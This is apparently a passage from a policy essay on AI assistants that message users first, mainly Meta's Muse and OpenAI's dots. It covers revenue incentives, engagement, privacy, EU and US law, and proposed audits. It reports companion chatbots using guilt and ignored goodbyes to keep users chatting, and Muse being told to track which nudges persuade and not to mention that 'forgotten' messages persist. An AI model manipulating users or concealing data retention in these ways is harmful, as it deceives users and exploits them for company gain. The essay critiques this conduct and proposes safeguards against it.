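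*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of Platformer's reporting, quotes Altman telling reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday". Billions of people are unlikely to pay a monthly subscription, so OpenAI would probably need income besides subscriptions.

Most people will use Meta's Muse for free, and heavy users can pay 20 or 100 dollars a month. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also expects that "over time we will profit by taking a small fee from transactions" (Fried, 2026, *Meta's new motto*). On an earnings call on 21 October, he added that businesses would pay the fee when Muse helped them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). By then, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, and a quarter of them used it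 daily. They used it most often for shopping, and the average purchase was over 200 dollars.

Meta normally builds a large audience for a product before trying to make money from it. Sunny K S reports in *Meta's Muse AI* that Zuckerberg told analysts the company would try to make money from Muse "somewhat sooner", because of computing costs and the amount of shopping already going on.

He also said that Meta earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its other apps and that he expects Muse to earn more. If the fee were 2 percent and Meta wanted 300 dollars a year from a user, she would have to spend 15,000 dollars a year through Muse, the equivalent of 75 purchases of 200 dollars. Subscriptions or a higher fee would reduce that figure, but a company with such a target still has a strong interest in how much its users buy.

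Osmonbekov points out that when people leave the browsing to Muse, Meta also gains influence over which sellers they find. The technology writer Azeem Azhar makes the same point about digital butlers in general in *Your agent, whose interests?* (Azhar, 2026). He writes that if they work, they end up "standing between you and everything you buy".

A fee on sales can also match the user's interests. If Muse finds Nadia the same flight for 100 euros less, she saves money and Meta still gets its fee. Her interests and Meta's conflict mainly over whether she should buy at all, which is the question a reminder about her savings raises.

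### OpenAI's promise and what outsiders can check

The Model Spec's "No other objectives" section, which bans pursuing revenue for OpenAI, also contains a promise about how the company trains its models. OpenAI's summary says it intends to optimize responses "for user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". Under that promise, OpenAI could train a dot to remind Nadia of the course because the reminder helps her save, but not because people who get reminders open the app more often.

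The word "non-beneficial" leaves room for judgment. If reminders bring Nadia back for ten minutes a week, someone has to decide whether those minutes were good for her, and OpenAI has both the data to judge this and a stake in the answer.

Outsiders can compare the published versions of the Spec, so they would notice if OpenAI deleted the promise. They can also use Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that OpenAI released in March 2026 to measure how closely its models follow the Spec. With their own accounts, they can check whether ChatGPT recommends some products unusually often.

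Users can't see what OpenAI rewarded during training, or which figures its managers look at when they decide how many notifications to send. OpenAI calls its Model Spec partly a target and accepts that its current models don't fully match it. It also says the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which includes features such as memory. A model could follow the Spec perfectly in every conversation while separate software decided to start three conversations a day. The Spec's promise would be more useful for goal reminders if it explicitly covered the decision to send a message.

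Anthropic has also said it does not want Claude to encourage engagement for its own sake, but outsiders have the same difficulty checking what happens inside the company.

### Messages that bring people back

Companies have already used chatbots to restart conversations. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked documents about a Meta project to train chatbots, which users could build in Meta's AI Studio, to message people first. Meta confirmed that it was testing the feature. A bot could follow up only within 14 days of a conversation the user had started, and only if the user had sent it at least five messages. If the user ignored the first follow-up, the bot was not to send another.

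Those limits are stricter than the ones many shops put on their marketing emails. But they depend on how much a person has chatted, and five messages about film music don't show that someone wants to hear from a bot again. One sample message asked whether the user had found any new favorite soundtracks. It served no goal the user had mentioned, and its most obvious purpose was to get a reply.

The best evidence on how manipulative such messages can be comes from companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan Uğuralp collected 1,200 replies from six popular apps to users who were saying goodbye. In five of the apps, an average of 37 percent of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. Some made the user feel guilty, some hinted at something the user would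 miss, and some ignored the goodbye. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing, used none of these tactics, so a company can evidently build a companion without them.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics in experiments with 3,300 adults in the United States. The manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times compared with an ordinary farewell. People stayed because they were curious or were angry and wanted to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. The anger was a form of reactance, so a message can raise a company's usage figures because people resent it.

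The same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app. A company that measured only chat length would miss this.

An assistant for errands has less reason to plead with Nadia when she closes it, but it could do something milder, such as answering her goodbye with "Before you go, I noticed something about your course fund." That message helps her if she is about to miss the deposit deadline. But if the assistant has noticed only that she is 20 euros behind, it is arousing her curiosity, as the companion apps do, and using her goal to do so.

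Muse's design includes some of what this requires. Time's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes internal instructions that users can find in Muse's files. Meta tells Muse to "strengthen your relationship" with the user and to record which prompts work best, for example, "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM."

"Better" could mean more considerate or more persuasive. Muse might message Nadia at ten at night because she is more likely to thank it then, or because she is tired and more likely to buy something. It could use the same record for either purpose. Muse also passes on general lessons, with names and other identifying details removed, so what it learns about persuading one person can help Meta persuade others. Meta did not dispute Time's findings, and replied that Muse remembers what matters to people in order to be a helpful assistant.

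### What the assistant has to know

The assistant needs only Nadia's remark from January and her request in June to mention the course under a list of fares. It needs much more information to notice conflicts she doesn't bring to it. It has to read her email, bank transactions or browser to notice that she is booking on an airline's website, and it has to know her location to notice that she is standing in a travel agency. It also has to keep looking, because it can't know in advance which purchase will matter.

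Muse wakes up at intervals and looks over the user's goals, according to 龙 in *扎克伯格谈Muse*, a Chinese report on an interview with Zuckerberg. *Time* found that Muse updates its notes every hour. The notes cover the user and the people the user mentions or corresponds with, including their disputes and how they met. If Nadia's sister has emailed her about losing her job, the assistant may have this in its notes, though the sister never agreed to that.

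More data would improve many reminders, so it is hard to satisfy both people who object to badly informed reminders and people who object to surveillance. Nadia can avoid much of this conflict by limiting reminders to purchases she makes through the assistant and accepting that it will miss the rest.

A user's goals can be sensitive even if the assistant knows nothing else about her. Someone who wants to cut down to two drinks a week, pay off 8,000 euros of card debt or conceive by next summer has told the assistant something about her health or finances, and a reminder can disclose it to anyone looking at her phone. An unscrupulous lender would pay well to know about the debt. European data protection law gives special protection to health information, which companies usually need explicit consent to process, but it doesn't give that special protection to information about debt.

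Goals that a user has never stated raise the greatest concern. Time reports that Muse is supposed to infer goals people "have not said out loud". A person who hasn't mentioned wanting to leave her husband has probably kept quiet on purpose. Zuckerberg wants an agent to show some discretion. In his example, Muse may know that a user is pregnant when it books a restaurant, but it should tell the restaurant as little as possible. That limits what the restaurant learns, but she may also not want Muse to have worked out that she is pregnant.

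The agent Zuckerberg hopes for would have even more information about its user. In an August essay quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that his own agent helps keep him healthy "by monitoring my sleep and then watching as I train".

Meta (2026) lists several protections in its launch announcement. Muse keeps each user's data on a separate virtual computer, does not share that data or the conversations with Meta's advertising systems, shows users a record of what it has done, and lets them tell it to forget things. But Meta trains its models on users' interactions unless they opt out, as Fried points out. Time also found that forgetting a fact does not necessarily erase the message in which the user shared it, and that Muse has instructions not to mention this.

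Meta has also promised a version of Muse that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds. This would stop Meta's staff from reading about Nadia's debts, but the software would still have access to them, and Meta would still write its instructions. Encryption therefore wouldn't prevent the assistant from recommending the account with the highest commission.

Users have some reason to want more than promises. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In August, the company agreed to an $18 billion settlement with 48 states over social media's effects on teenagers' mental health, according to Veiga (2026) in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*.

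### Reminders the law requires and manipulation it forbids

A few laws already cover messages that users did not request. Two US states require some chatbots to interrupt users, and the European Union forbids certain ways of influencing people.

| Law | Whom it protects | Main rule | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 243 | Users of companion chatbots whom the operator knows to be minors | At least every three hours, remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | 1 January 2026 |
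| New York, General Business Law, Article 47 | All users of AI companions | Tell them they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours | 5 November 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Everyone in the EU | No harmful manipulation or exploitation of vulnerable people | 2 February 2025 |

The Californian notice resembles a goal reminder because it interrupts people for their own good. But every minor gets the same notice, so the company can send it without knowing anyone's goals. The notice also works against the company's interest in longer conversations, which may be why legislators thought they had to require it. An earlier draft of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people chatting, but the legislature removed that provision.

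Neither state wrote its law with tasks such as flight searches in mind. California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and exempts those that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Meta offers Muse to people aged 18 and over (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*), so the break notices for minors should rarely apply to it.

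New York law defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, keeping up a dialogue about personal matters and asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt. Speaking first is therefore part of what makes a program a companion. The law exempts systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so a dot that sorts invoices is probably exempt. Meta markets Muse for errands but, according to Time, also instructs it "You are becoming someone," which makes it harder to classify.

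Even if both laws applied to Nadia's assistant, they wouldn't help with the savings account. She already knows that she is talking to software, and she wouldn't learn about the 60 euros from a notice every three hours.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts a person's behavior by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban can apply even if the company did not intend the distortion. Companies that violate it can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

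Nadia's loss of 7.50 euros is far too small to count as significant harm. Suppose instead that the assistant falsely told her she would lose her place at the nursing school unless she moved all her savings into a risky investment that night, and she lost the money. That could well meet every condition. Most commercial steering falls between these cases. The Act's introductory text adds that common and lawful advertising practices should not count as harmful manipulation in themselves.

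Another part of Article 5 bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again where this seriously distorts people's behaviour and causes significant harm. An assistant that learned of a user's debts from her stated goal and then pushed expensive loans on her might violate it. This matters in practice now that people in the EU can use dots.

Ordinary consumer law probably protects users more against the hidden commission. Under the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices, a company misleads consumers if it hides the commercial purpose of a message and this is likely to affect what they buy. The assistant would therefore have to make clear that the bank is paying for the recommendation, but it would not have to mention the better account.

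### What companies can say in reply

The companies' strongest answer is that an assistant that never speaks first is much less useful than it could be. Ortutay reports that Zuckerberg wrote that personal agents would work "24/7 on your behalf" on people's health, careers and finances. An agent that can only answer questions can't do that. Casey Newton of Platformer estimated that his dot did about two hours of work for about 15 minutes of his own effort. This was one journalist's impression of a few tasks, but at least some other people would probably benefit in the same way.

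They can also defend the fee on sales. A subscription at 20 dollars a month comes to 240 dollars a year, which people who struggle to save are the least able to pay. If only subscribers could have an assistant, those who might gain most from a reminder would get none. I find this a serious argument for a free version, but not for putting a paid recommendation in a reminder about someone's goal.

The value of speaking first can justify sending Nadia the message about saving 500 a month, warning her about the deposit, or telling her about interest rates. It can't justify recommending the 3 percent account over the 3.5 percent one, because recommending the 3.5 percent account would create more value for her.

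### Keeping the two kinds of message apart

The simplest safeguard is to keep anything that earns the company money out of goal reminders. The assistant tells Nadia where her savings stand, and if she then asks for a better account, it compares accounts in a separate answer and states any commission in euros. Stating the commission protects people much less on its own, since they may skim past it or even take it as a sign of honesty.

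The company can also judge reminders by whether users are later glad of them and make progress, instead of by visits and purchases. It would have to keep sales figures, and any record of when a person is most easily persuaded, out of the software that times the reminders.

Nadia should also be able to see each stored goal and delete it along with the message it came from. She should still get reminders if she declines a product, and turning them off shouldn't make the rest of the assistant worse. Meta's 2025 rule that a bot should stop after one unanswered message would also be worth keeping.

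An outside auditor could test for the bias toward silence without seeing any code. She would open many test accounts with the same savings goal and the same permission for reminders, and have each ask for help booking a similar 900-euro trip. Half would book through sellers that pay the company a fee, and half through sellers that don't. If the assistant mentions the goal in 50 percent of the cases without a fee and 40 percent of the cases with one, the auditor would need about 390 accounts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The company would have to let her open the accounts, tell her which sellers pay, and promise not to treat test accounts differently. She could check that promise only by making the accounts hard to recognize.

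Such a test would not detect a company whose assistant says too little about savings whoever the seller is. To detect this, the auditor would have to compare the assistant with one whose maker earns nothing from sales, or with the terms users wrote for themselves. For example, if Nadia asked for a sentence about her savings with every purchase above 200 euros, anyone she lets see her records can count how often she got one.
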